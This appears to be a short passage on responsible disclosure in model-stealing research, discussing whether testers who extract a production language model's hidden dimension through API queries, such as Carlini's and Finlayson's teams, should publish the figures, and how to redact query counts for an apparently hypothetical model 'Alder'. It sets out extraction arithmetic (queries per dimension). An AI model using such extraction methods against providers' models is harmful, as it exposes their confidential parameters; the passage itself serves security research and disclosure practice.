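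Carlini and colleagues withheld the numbers OpenAI had confirmed, which helped OpenAI less than it had hoped because an estimate appeared the same month. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimate was right. The best argument for withholding a current model's dimension is that publishing the confirmed numbers would have given OpenAI good reason to refuse the next tester who asked it to confirm or deny a result. Readers lost very little by not having them. Finlayson and colleagues report no confirmation from OpenAI, so they had no confidential answer to protect, and publishing an estimate was defensible. They should have given the measured range in their abstract, which mentions only 4,096, and said whether OpenAI knew.

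To keep Alder's number of hidden dimensions secret, the tester should also remove figures that reveal it. Alder's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is public, and extracting the final layer takes 12,500 queries for each hidden dimension, so anyone who read "25 million queries" in the tester's article could divide and get 2,000. The published version should say "under 40 million" instead, and leave out the $125 and the 2,100 prompts.
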